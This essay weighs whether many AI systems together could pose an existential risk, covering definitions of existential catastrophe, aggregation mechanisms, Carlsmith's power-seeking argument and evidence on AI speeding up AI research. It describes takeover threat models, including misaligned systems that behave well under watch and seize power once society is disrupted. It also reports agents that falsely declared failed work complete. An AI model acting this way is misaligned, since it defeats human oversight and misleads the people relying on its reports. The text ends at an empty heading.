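# Could the combined effect of many AI systems be an existential risk?

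## What would make a combined effect existential

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another loss from which humanity could never recover. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of such risk for more than twenty years, usually imagining a single, extremely capable system that pursues goals nobody intended and that nobody can stop. A different worry concerns the ordinary AI systems that companies, governments and individuals already use in very large numbers. Perhaps none of these could do fatal harm alone. Whether they could do it together depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe and on how the effects of many systems combine.

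### Permanence and the three endpoints

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) originally defined the term in *Existential Risks*, calling a risk existential if a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened this to a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", where potential means, roughly, the range of good futures still open to us. Ord leaves the exact threshold vague, but he does require that most of that potential be lost, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*.

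Both definitions require the loss to be permanent, so they exclude many events that most people would call catastrophic. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. Ord likewise excludes new dark ages. Such disasters are global catastrophes, which do severe harm worldwide but leave recovery possible. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set the lower bound at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, and give the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical examples. Some authors also count extinction as a global catastrophe. For AI, the distinction that matters is whether people can repair the harm.

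*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three ways humanity could lose its future for good, including extinction and irreversible collapse. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so even the death of billions falls short of it. Because people live scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, a process able to wreck the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse that lasts for centuries doesn't qualify if recovery remains possible, and recovery need not bring back today's states or technologies.

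The remaining endpoint is permanent disempowerment. Humans might be numerous, healthy and even rich, yet have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also treats the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe. Of the three endpoints, this is the most contestable. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that it involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and they stress that people delegate decisions all the time without losing the ability to take them back. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly distinguishes "bounded" loss of control from a "strict" form that no later action could repair.

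Disempowerment also complicates the arithmetic. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, let E be the event that humanity reaches any of the three endpoints, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki then split the probability of E like this:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

They offer no estimates, so the numbers here are invented. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of recovering from it is 95%, the existential risk is 0.5%. A further 2% chance that humanity slides into permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe first raises the total to 2.5%, five times as much. An estimate based only on the chances of disaster and recovery leaves out this second route, which may well matter most for a combined effect of many systems.

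### How many systems can add up

Cars together warm the climate, although no single car changes it, and inspecting each one for faults would not reveal the warming. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses greenhouse gases as a comparison for this reason. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "diffusion effects" for what happens when AI models are widely deployed and interact, including the emergence of collective capabilities that nobody could predict from one model. Grey and Segerie make the related point that such risks can arise even if no individual system behaves badly.

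Exhaust fumes have a large combined effect because they accumulate. Many things can have a large combined effect in at least four other ways, which call for different evidence.

In some cases, any one system could cause an existential catastrophe alone, and the number of systems matters only because each one adds another chance of this happening. If each of n systems has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million systems and a one-in-a-million chance each, that is about 63%. This is the familiar worry about a single dangerous machine, repeated across many machines. The figure also depends on the assumption of independence, which fails for a million copies of one model because if the model is safe in the relevant respect, so are all its copies.

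Shared design makes disaster more likely when disaster requires every system to fail together. Suppose a thousand hospitals each use software that fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals are in trouble on a normal day, and their neighbours can take the patients. If all thousand run the same software with the same flaw, they all fail on the same day and none can take another's patients, even though the average number of failures is unchanged. This is the danger of a monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same or very similar models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes monoculture from the case in which several different models fail at the same time, so having a variety of suppliers does not by itself prove safety.

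AI systems can also do harm by influencing one another, even if they share no flaw. In traffic, for example, a driver brakes, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and a kilometre back the cars stop, though every car works as it should. The similar worry about AI is about agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, in settings such as financial markets where each responds to what the others do. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists risks such as poor communication, echo chambers, emergent distrust and the mismanagement of shared resources. It also lists "meta-risks", which cause no damage themselves but turn simple faults into complicated ones that engineers find hard or impossible to trace and repair.

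A different possibility is that many systems together replace something society relied on. For example, each household that buys a car takes a few fares from the local bus company, until the company closes the route. People without cars are then stuck, even though nothing malfunctioned and nobody voted to abolish the bus. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar pattern in delegation to AI, where each decision to hand over a task may be reasonable, but together the decisions weaken the institutions through which people challenge outcomes and change course. Searching for faulty systems would not reveal this problem.

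Finally, small harms can accumulate, as the exhaust does. Kasirzadeh's candidates include disinformation, insecure devices, surveillance and economic disruption. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes a more modest claim, applying Ord's concept of an existential risk factor to AI. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, but need not be an existential risk itself. If AI eroded trust between governments and a nuclear war then ended civilisation, AI would have been a risk factor even though it didn't directly cause the deaths. It is easier to establish that AI is a risk factor than that accumulated AI harms would bring civilisation down, and the two claims should be kept separate.

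### Sudden and slow routes

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two pathways to existential catastrophe. On the decisive pathway, one abrupt event ends humanity or ruins its prospects, and the usual cause is one extremely capable system. The stock example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips, which removes the humans who might switch it off. On the accumulative pathway, smaller AI-caused disruptions weaken society over time until a possibly modest trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Many systems together can also cause harm suddenly. A shared flaw could disable thousands of them in an afternoon, and Grey and Segerie accordingly allow for both decisive and accumulative systemic risks.

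One objection to slow routes rests on a definition rather than on evidence. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. He adds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Read literally, this definition excludes most of what people fear from accumulated harm.

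That would be an odd way to settle the matter, because a civilisation that loses every prospect of recovery over fifty years has lost as much as one that loses it in a day. Ord's treatment of other risks doesn't fit such a strict reading either. In the passages Convergence Analysis collects, his concern about climate change is that present actions may lock in a disaster that arrives much later, and he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return. He would even count an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress, which might seem minor at the time. So the decisive event can be the moment when recovery becomes impossible, however long the causes took to build up. The stipulation then excludes a sum of harms that is terrible but leaves recovery open, which seems right.

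Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway meets this test fairly easily, since it ends in a trigger and a collapse. Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit to the test because it may have no trigger and no identifiable date on which humans lost control.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, offers a way to handle such cases. Greaves starts from the view that an existential catastrophe is a type of event, but one of the definitions in her survey simply compares two times. Write V(t) for the expected value of the future given the objective chances at time t, and V₀ for the expected value, at the earlier time, if humanity were to die out at once and painlessly. An existential catastrophe occurs between t₁ and t₂ if

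V(t₁) − V(t₂) > α × (V(t₁) − V₀)

where α is some large fraction; Greaves mentions 90% and allows 50%. Suppose humanity's prospects shrink each year by 3% of what they were at the start. No single year comes anywhere near a threshold of one half, yet after seventeen years the loss stands at 51% and the catastrophe has happened. The definition needs no decisive moment.

On this definition, a catastrophe can also be existential without anyone noticing. In one of Greaves' examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly uses AI to make its rule permanent, while the population still rationally hopes for liberation. The catastrophe happens at the takeover, and anyone who later discovered the truth would only be learning that it had already happened. The definition is weakest in its appeal to objective chances, because someone has to say which theory of human societies provides them.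 Greaves acknowledges this difficulty.

The definition therefore doesn't exclude slow routes, at least on any reading consistent with how Ord uses the term. The burden of proof is still heavy. As Sienicki and Sienicki observe, a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't show that it never will, so a claim of permanence needs an explanation of what would permanently prevent recovery.

### How widely people use AI at the end of 2026

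Combined effects need wide deployment, which already exists. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide, and over 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese-language report of 3 December 2026 that relays Bloomberg. In February the figures were 900 million and 50 million. OpenAI also has more than two million business customers, CTV News reported.

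These numbers measure reach, which bears most directly on the danger that many systems fail together, because a flaw in one company's models can now affect a very large share of humanity within a week. They measure dependence much less well. A tax office that has dismissed its assessors can't easily stop using AI, but the statistics may count it as one customer, the same as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and could stop tomorrow.

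User counts also miss much of the work AI systems do unattended. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its APIs, which other companies' software uses to call its models, processed more than 15 billion tokens (fragments of text) per minute. It also reported that Codex, its programming agent, had passed two million weekly users, a fivefold increase. One user can run several agents on the same project, each building on what the others produce, so the number of users is a poor guide to how many systems are running or how often they act on one another's output.

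## The argument from large effects to large dangers

A technology with more than a billion weekly users will change the world a great deal, and it seems easy to infer that it might also ruin the world. Writers on AI risk have discussed versions of this reasoning since at least 2018, but they drew two different conclusions from it, only one of which is about danger.

### Important to influence, or dangerous?

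Garfinkel (2018) described what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He was speaking to effective altruists, people who try to work out where their time and money will do the most good, and quite a few of them had begun to move their careers towards AI. The argument's premises are that what happens to future generations matters most, that technology will probably make their world very different from ours, and that AI will probably cause some of the largest changes. If so, working on AI should give a person leverage over the future. This reasoning doesn't assume that AI will be harmful, and it would also apply to a technology that everybody expected to be wonderful.

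Garfinkel found the premises plausible but the inference weak. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well could have done little that would foreseeably benefit us today, and neither could the early developers of electricity or the wheel. Garfinkel argued that people have leverage only when something could go either way and its outcome, good or bad, will last far into the future.

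The usual name for this reasoning, the "argument from large impacts", comes from Ngo (2019), *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. Ngo listed it last of six arguments, without necessarily endorsing any of them. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. In the weak version, AGI will transform the economy at least as much as industrialisation did, and so will change the long-term future. In the strong version, AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Since intelligence gave us our control over the world, more intelligent entities will end up controlling our future unless we find a reliable way to prevent it.

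Only the strong version of the argument concludes that AI is dangerous, and it rests entirely on comparing our intelligence with that of AI systems, not on the size of AI's effects. The research group AI Impacts therefore treats it as a separate argument about a "second species".

The same group's pages show how easily the two conclusions can be confused. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, introduces an argument that advanced AI "poses an existential risk to humanity". It then gives five steps: advanced AI will probably have a large impact compared with other developments; it is therefore more likely to alter humanity's long-term course; developments with large effects on the future are more likely to be worth influencing; AI looks possible to influence; so AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence. These steps do not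 reach the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which Grace and Nathan Young published in August 2024, makes the step from large effects to large dangers. Its two-line argument is that AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and that "Large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks". The page lists Ngo as someone who had discussed this argument favourably, although in the general form of his own argument he had concluded only that it would be valuable to investigate how to direct AI's impact.

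Being worth influencing is different from being dangerous. A cure for every cancer would be worth influencing, because somebody has to decide who gets it first, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's survival. A nearby star about to explode might threaten everyone, and there might be nothing useful anyone could do about it.

The two-line version makes a more modest claim about chances, which a toy calculation partly supports. Suppose a technology's net effect follows a bell curve centred on a benefit of 1, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and catastrophe begins at −5. The chance of catastrophe is then about one in a billion. If the technology had five times the effect, with centre and spread both multiplied by five, the chance would be 2.3%. At fifty times, it would be nearly 14%. However large the effect grows, the chance of catastrophe stays below 16%, which is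 the chance that this technology does more harm than good. If the original centre were 3 instead of 1, that limit would be about 0.13%. A larger effect therefore makes catastrophe more likely, but the limit depends on how likely the technology is to do net harm, which we can't infer from the size of its effect.

Garfinkel drew much the same lesson and looked for mechanisms. In the 2018 talk he considered political instability, decisions that become locked in, and accidents. His slides for another talk, *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, add the worry that technology might push institutions and values into a bad state that is hard to leave. He was cautious about all of these, and said that even a mid-sized war might have no effect that lasted for generations. In *Fireside Chat*, a later conversation with Anderljung, he still spoke of around half a dozen "vaguely sketched"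 arguments that work on AI could make the far future much better or worse.

### What "in aggregate" adds

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes one mechanism in much more detail. A system seeks power, in his sense, when it tries to gain or keep things that help with almost any goal, such as money, computing capacity or control of infrastructure. His argument has six premises:

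1. It will become possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them.
2. People will have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways on a large scale, say by collectively doing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
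5. Some of this power-seeking will scale "(in aggregate)" until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Because of the words in brackets, the argument doesn't assume that one system must dominate the world. Carlsmith rejects that assumption and points out that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run. If ten thousand AI systems each acquired 0.005% of the world's productive capital, they would together own half of it, and none would need to be larger than a big company.

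A catastrophe doesn't require any single terrible decision. Carlsmith observes that one company's choice to deploy a system may add very little to the risk, yet the misaligned behaviour of many uncoordinated systems can add up to a catastrophe that no single system or deployment caused. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections for anyone who gives them the right rewards, but they would seize power if they had a good opportunity. Somebody would always have an excellent reason to give them a bit more influence, and people who refused their help would lose to people who accepted it.

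In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call a related route "supernumerosity". Software is easy to copy, so the population of capable systems could grow quickly, and if the systems cooperated, their numbers might give them great collective power. In Carlsmith's version, one system's failure could set off another's even if the systems don't cooperate. A misaligned system might behave well for years because it expects humans to catch it if it misbehaves, and misbehave only after other misaligned systems have disrupted society enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

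AI systems that seek power compete with one another as well as with us, so what one gains another may lose. Their combined effect disempowers humanity only if they take power mainly from humans. Chimpanzees show that this can happen, since they have not regained their forests even though humans compete with one another. But we can't infer it from the number of systems alone.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that defenders of the argument must show not only that power is useful to AI agents, but that a wide range of agents would pursue it far enough that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that AI systems are misaligned wouldn't be enough either, since a system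 that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

Thorstad uses a later wording of Carlsmith's premises that omits the words "in aggregate". The omission matters because many systems that each overreach slightly could together do what none of them would attempt, just as taxpayers who each hide a little income can bankrupt a treasury without wanting to. Each system can therefore overreach less than Thorstad requires, but the small excesses must still concern power and push in the same direction.

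Carlsmith sharply distinguishes harm by AI systems that seek power from harm by systems that don't. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Similarly, a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice and correct such a problem before it became existential, and he leaves these scenarios out of his estimate.

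That directly challenges anyone who fears the combined effect of ordinary systems, most of which have no goals. The best answer comes from Carlsmith's own comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem remains unsolved. Carbon dioxide has no goals, but correction has failed so far because very many people contribute to the harm, most of them gain from doing so, and some deny that it exists. Carlsmith uses the example to show that warnings about power-seeking machines might not be enough, but it also shows that harm can continue despite warnings even when there is no intelligent opponent. Still, he is right that an opponent makes correction harder, so an argument that doesn't involve one needs another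 reason to expect correction to fail.

An event can also do great damage without coming close to disempowering people. Carlsmith notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about sixteen trillion. Americans kept control of their future through both disasters.

### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets out the full case for an existential combined effect, so the version below is a reconstruction. It combines Garfinkel's demand for a lasting outcome with Carlsmith's aggregate clause and concern with correction, but drops the requirement that any system seek power.

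1. AI gives people and machines powers that earlier technologies did not give them.
2. Very many people and organisations deploy systems with these powers, and no one system could cause an existential catastrophe alone.
3. The harmful effects of these systems add up or amplify one another, instead of cancelling.
4. People and institutions fail to notice or stop the combined harm in time.
5. The resulting loss is permanent: extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a loss of control that humans can never reverse.

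If all five premises hold, the combined effect of many AI systems is an existential catastrophe. What each premise contributes is clearest when we imagine the other four holding without it.

A catastrophe is existential only if its damage is permanent. Suppose AI systems across three continents bring down electricity grids, hospitals and food distribution together, nobody manages to stop the failures spreading, and hundreds of millions of people die. Sixty years later, the survivors' grandchildren have rebuilt their cities and govern themselves. This would be among the worst events in history, but it would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

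A dangerous effect can also be corrected before it becomes an existential catastrophe. If companies everywhere handed their purchasing to AI agents, the agents might learn to hoard grain. Each agent's hoarding would make hoarding more profitable for the others, and if this continued, famine would cause governments to collapse permanently. But governments watch the price of bread closely, so they might switch the agents off within a month, leaving a political scandal but no lasting collapse.

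Large effects from many AI systems do not create a large danger if they cancel each other out. For example, political parties in every country might acquire AI systems that persuade far better than any human, at a time when no regulator can act and a population united behind one manipulator could never free itself. If all the parties persuade equally well, voters may still end up roughly where they started.

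Wide deployment distinguishes catastrophes caused by many ordinary AI systems from those caused by a few extraordinary ones. Suppose that only three governments have advanced AI, that each uses it to command its weapons, and that interactions among the three systems lead to a war that nobody survives. The powers are new, the effects combine, correction fails and the loss is permanent. This is an existential catastrophe, but a few extraordinary systems caused it without any contribution from the ordinary systems in offices and phones.

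The premise about new powers differs from the others because a catastrophe could happen without it being true. For example, governments worldwide might use AI to run a surveillance system so complete that no one could ever overthrow them, even though clerks with ordinary databases could have run the same system just as well. Humanity would have lost its future through the combined effect of many AI systems, but AI would have made no difference. We need the premise to attribute the catastrophe to AI, and to explain why AI would cause one when earlier technologies have not.

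The last two premises, failed correction and permanence, overlap because a loss of control that humans can never reverse is also a permanent failure of correction. But they cover different periods. Failed correction concerns the years before the loss, when the institutions that might respond are still mostly intact, while permanence concerns whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards. The same cause can prevent both correction and repair. For example, AI systems might first replace the officials who notice problems and later leave nobody who knows how to do their work.

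The argument from large effects gives very little support to the claim that many AI systems together could be an existential risk. Large effects are evidence that AI has new powers and is widely deployed. They are weak evidence that harms combine, because beneficial uses could have equally large effects. They have almost no bearing on whether attempts to correct the harms would fail or whether the loss would be permanent.

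### Does it prove too much?

AI Impacts itself raised the most natural objection to the two-line argument. Whether the world's electricity stays on has an enormous effect on society, yet nobody regards electricity producers as an existential risk. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher's reply to the list, objects more broadly that if we treat AI as a mysterious multiplier of everything humans do, we can turn any human failing into the end of the world, and that we could do the same with electricity.

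The electricity objection succeeds against the two-line argument, because electricity fully satisfies the premise about size. Electricity also gave people new powers and spread almost everywhere, and its failures can combine, as when one overloaded line takes down a whole grid. But it doesn't satisfy two of the five premises, those about correction and permanence. A blackout is obvious to everyone in it, engineers know how to restart a grid, and electricity can't stop people from switching it off. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain how it would prevent correction, not just argue that it will be bigger than electricity. Systems that seek power might prevent correction, and so might a change that was too gradual for anyone to notice or that removed the people who do the correcting.

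Electricity may also be the wrong comparison. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) uses it as a model for AI as a general-purpose technology, but argues that if AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains, the closest parallels will be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. His slides report the view that farming arguably brought a long-lasting fall in average welfare and freedom that people found hard to escape. Anderljung and Garfinkel discuss how slavery became a massive institution and hierarchies replaced decentralised decisions.

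The spread of farming is probably the closest historical case to what the five premises describe. Many farms, none of them dangerous, together changed society for the worse, and this required no accident or malice. But the loss was not permanent. According to the same slides, the industrial era brought a long-lasting rise in welfare and freedom, and humanity has arguably never been further from extinction by hunger. The example therefore supports the premises about combination and correction but counts against the one about permanence.

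A second objection is that AI's vast effects may be partly a product of how much we group under the word "AI". AI Impacts asks why we should count advanced AI as one development, when we could as easily count a single algorithmic tweak, or all of modern science, as one. The more we group together, the bigger the development. Garfinkel concedes in his slides that what exactly counts as AI is "a bit arbitrary".

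This objection is nearly fatal to ranking developments by importance, because the ranking changes with the labels. Danger depends less on labels. Cows, cars and cement works have little else in common, but it makes sense to treat them as one problem because they all warm the same atmosphere. Grouping things together is justified when they act on the same thing or on one another. Trading agents in one market meet this test, and so do a thousand products built on one company's model. A spam filter and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins don't meet it, and calling them both AI doesn't connect them. The argument therefore survives the objection, but in a narrower form. Its premises have to hold for particular groups of systems, and adding up the effects of everything sold as AI doesn't show that they do.

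A question on the same page is whether AI's impact is large relative to a world with no AI or to one that stays as it is today forever. Neither world is likely. A more useful comparison is with a world where people deploy the same technology more slowly, or with more variety and better safeguards, because they can still choose to do that.

An action that could have large effects is dangerous only if there is some reason to expect it to make bad outcomes more likely. Even trivial acts can have large effects, as when a butterfly's wingbeat starts a storm. AI Impacts remarks that if large effects meant large risks, perhaps we should never leave the house. But staying at home might start a storm too, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. The possible storms therefore cancel out when we compare the risks of going out and staying home, even if one of them really happens.

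This answer could also weaken the case for worrying about AI's large effects. Garfinkel tells Anderljung that people had good ethical reasons to stop Genghis Khan, but that nobody can say whether his conquests were good or bad for the world in the long run, given the trade networks they left behind. If AI's distant effects are just as hard to judge, the possible good and bad effects cancel out too, and their size gives us no reason for alarm. I don't think this uncertainty extends to the existential cases, though.

 

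The survivors of a conquest can build something better, but nothing that follows extinction can compensate the people who would have lived. Since later improvements can make up only for disasters that people recover from, an argument from large effects to existential risk has to include a mechanism that makes extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment more likely.

Corporations and states are the hardest case for this argument. There are many of them, they are more capable than any individual, and they often pursue goals that few of their members share. AI Impacts notes that the reasoning about competent agents with bad goals seems to apply to them as well, which calls for an explanation of why they are not existential risks. Garfinkel compares a misaligned AI system to a profit-maximising corporation that causes social harms its own shareholders don't want.

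For states, the conclusion may be true. States built the nuclear arsenals, and as Garfinkel remarks, nuclear war has almost happened. An argument doesn't obviously prove too much if it implies that rivalry between nuclear powers is an existential danger.

Carlsmith gives a different answer for corporations in a footnote. He argues that human organisations can do more than individuals, but are still limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a corporation without humans would not be. A company needs employees to carry out anything monstrous, and some of them will refuse, leak or resign. It also needs customers, who can go elsewhere. These checks sometimes work badly, but every company is subject to them.

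*Ten counter-arguments* questions whether humanity has any control to lose, arguing that nobody steers its future even now and that the future emerges from conflicting incentives. A commenter on the post accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion, that such incentives could leave companies without people in charge even if nobody wants that. Suppose a board insists that its chief executive consult an AI assistant, and the chief executive overrules the assistant and turns out to be wrong. The shareholders care only about results, so they trust the assistant a little more next time, and their competitors do the same. Each step in this direction removes some of the people whose presence explains why corporations have been safe so far.

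## Are AI's powers far beyond those of past technologies?

Most of the powers people attribute to AI have precedents in older technologies. Steam engines regulated their own speed in the eighteenth century, people came to use electricity in almost every trade, and they have copied software for almost nothing for decades. Sienicki and Sienicki find it hard to defend the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, and they argue that the combination of powers is what is new. The premise that AI gives people and machines new powers therefore needs testing one property at a time. The premise that AI is widely deployed looks safer, now that one chatbot has over a billion weekly users, but far fewer people have the newest powers.

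### Five properties and their precedents

Electricity is the closest precedent for AI's generality. Economists call it a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, prompts many further inventions and keeps improving. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three characteristics. But electricity only supplies energy, and somebody had to invent the lift and the refrigerator before it could carry people between floors or keep food cold. A language model can often take on a new task when somebody describes it in a sentence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that some uses still need new data or a lot of engineering, and that a task which looks new may closely resemble material from the model's training. Still, in the easiest cases, finding a new use now takes a few minutes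 of typing instead of years of engineering, and this includes harmful uses that no developer foresaw.

Software and the internet made it cheap to copy tools such as spreadsheets, but an accountant still had to use them. Copying an AI model also copies some of the accountant's skill. Running the copies is expensive, however. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion. He expects the American buildout to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification or telecommunications took in their booms. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, which governments can guard and inspect. Large-scale AI work has a similar bottleneck in its data centres, but a published model file has no such bottleneck.

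Speed is the least novel of the five. The telegraph carried news faster than any messenger, and ballistic missiles left leaders only minutes to decide about nuclear war. AI brings comparable speed to work that used to need judgement, such as writing a program or replying to a competitor's offer, so human deliberation may become the slowest part of many more processes. AI Impacts lists an argument that events could move too fast for people to make meaningful choices, and replies that AI can speed up human participation too. For example, an official who has a good summary of ten thousand objections may well decide sooner than one who has to read them all. This reply is weaker when checking the work takes as long as doing it.

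Machines also acted without step-by-step direction long before AI. In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a governor, a pair of spinning balls that closed the valve when the engine ran too fast, so nobody had to adjust the steam by hand. A governor applies one fixed rule to one quantity. An AI agent chooses a step, carries it out, observes the result and chooses another, in tasks its developers may never have considered. How much it can do depends on its reliability and on the tools and permissions people give it. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test of ten models in one programming tool, in which 641 of the 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. An agent that wrongly reports success can do less than it appears to and is harder to supervise.

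Past technologies are poor precedents for AI's role in research. Some did contribute to their own improvement. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. But steam engines never designed better engines, whereas AI systems now propose ideas, write the code to test them and interpret the results, including in research on AI itself.

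No earlier technology had all five properties. Electricity has many uses but does nothing without direction. A computer virus copies itself and acts without direction, but it can do only the few things its author programmed. The combination of properties gives the first premise some support. How much depends mostly on AI's ability to do research, because a technology that speeds up the invention of other technologies would eventually strengthen the other properties too.

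### How much AI speeds up research

AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow. No past technology did anything comparable. Proofs are a favourable case, though, because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can check them line by line without running an experiment.

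Progress in AI is harder to attribute to AI, because companies also keep buying more computing power. The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining the developer Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, staffing figures and about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

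The doubling is less certain than it sounds. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

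If the doubling is real, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it and on the efficiency with which researchers use that power. Let c be the growth rate of computing power and m the growth rate of efficiency, so that capability grows at c + m. If capability growth doubles and c stays the same, the new growth rate of efficiency is

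m′ = 2(c + m) − c = c + 2m

When c equals m, efficiency has to improve three times as fast as before. Improving it takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and that computing power doesn't increase, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra settles on about ten times the labour, because researchers make the easy discoveries first, and mentions that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

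That tenfold figure depends heavily on the overall speed-up it starts from. With a speed-up of 1.4, the same arithmetic gives efficiency growing 1.8 times as fast and a labour gain of only about 3.2. The calculation also assumes that extra labour can substitute for other things researchers need. If a researcher spends half her week writing code and the other half on work that AI can't do, she could at most double her output even if AI wrote all her code instantly. Kwa, a METR researcher, has similarly argued that a large increase in Anthropic's code output need not speed up research progress equally, although some of his colleagues disagree.

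Tests of whole research projects have had less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of two and one out of six. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

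Kirgis and colleagues used a small sample of two papers, the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and developers have since released stronger models than Claude Opus 4.8, the main model in the study. Even so, the result is compatible with METR's. A laboratory where people choose the direction and AI does most of the engineering could work much faster than before, even if the same AI would waste a week when left alone. Later models may have closed part of this gap, but outsiders may struggle to tell. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also published by METR, reports that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

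All of this supports the premise of new powers more than the premise of wide deployment. AI companies use stronger models internally than the ones they sell, and a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz estimates that they run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. A catastrophe that began with faster research inside one company would fit the older worry about a few extraordinary systems. It would involve the combined effect of many systems only after the results had spread, as new models or other inventions that many people could use.

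### A century of progress in a decade

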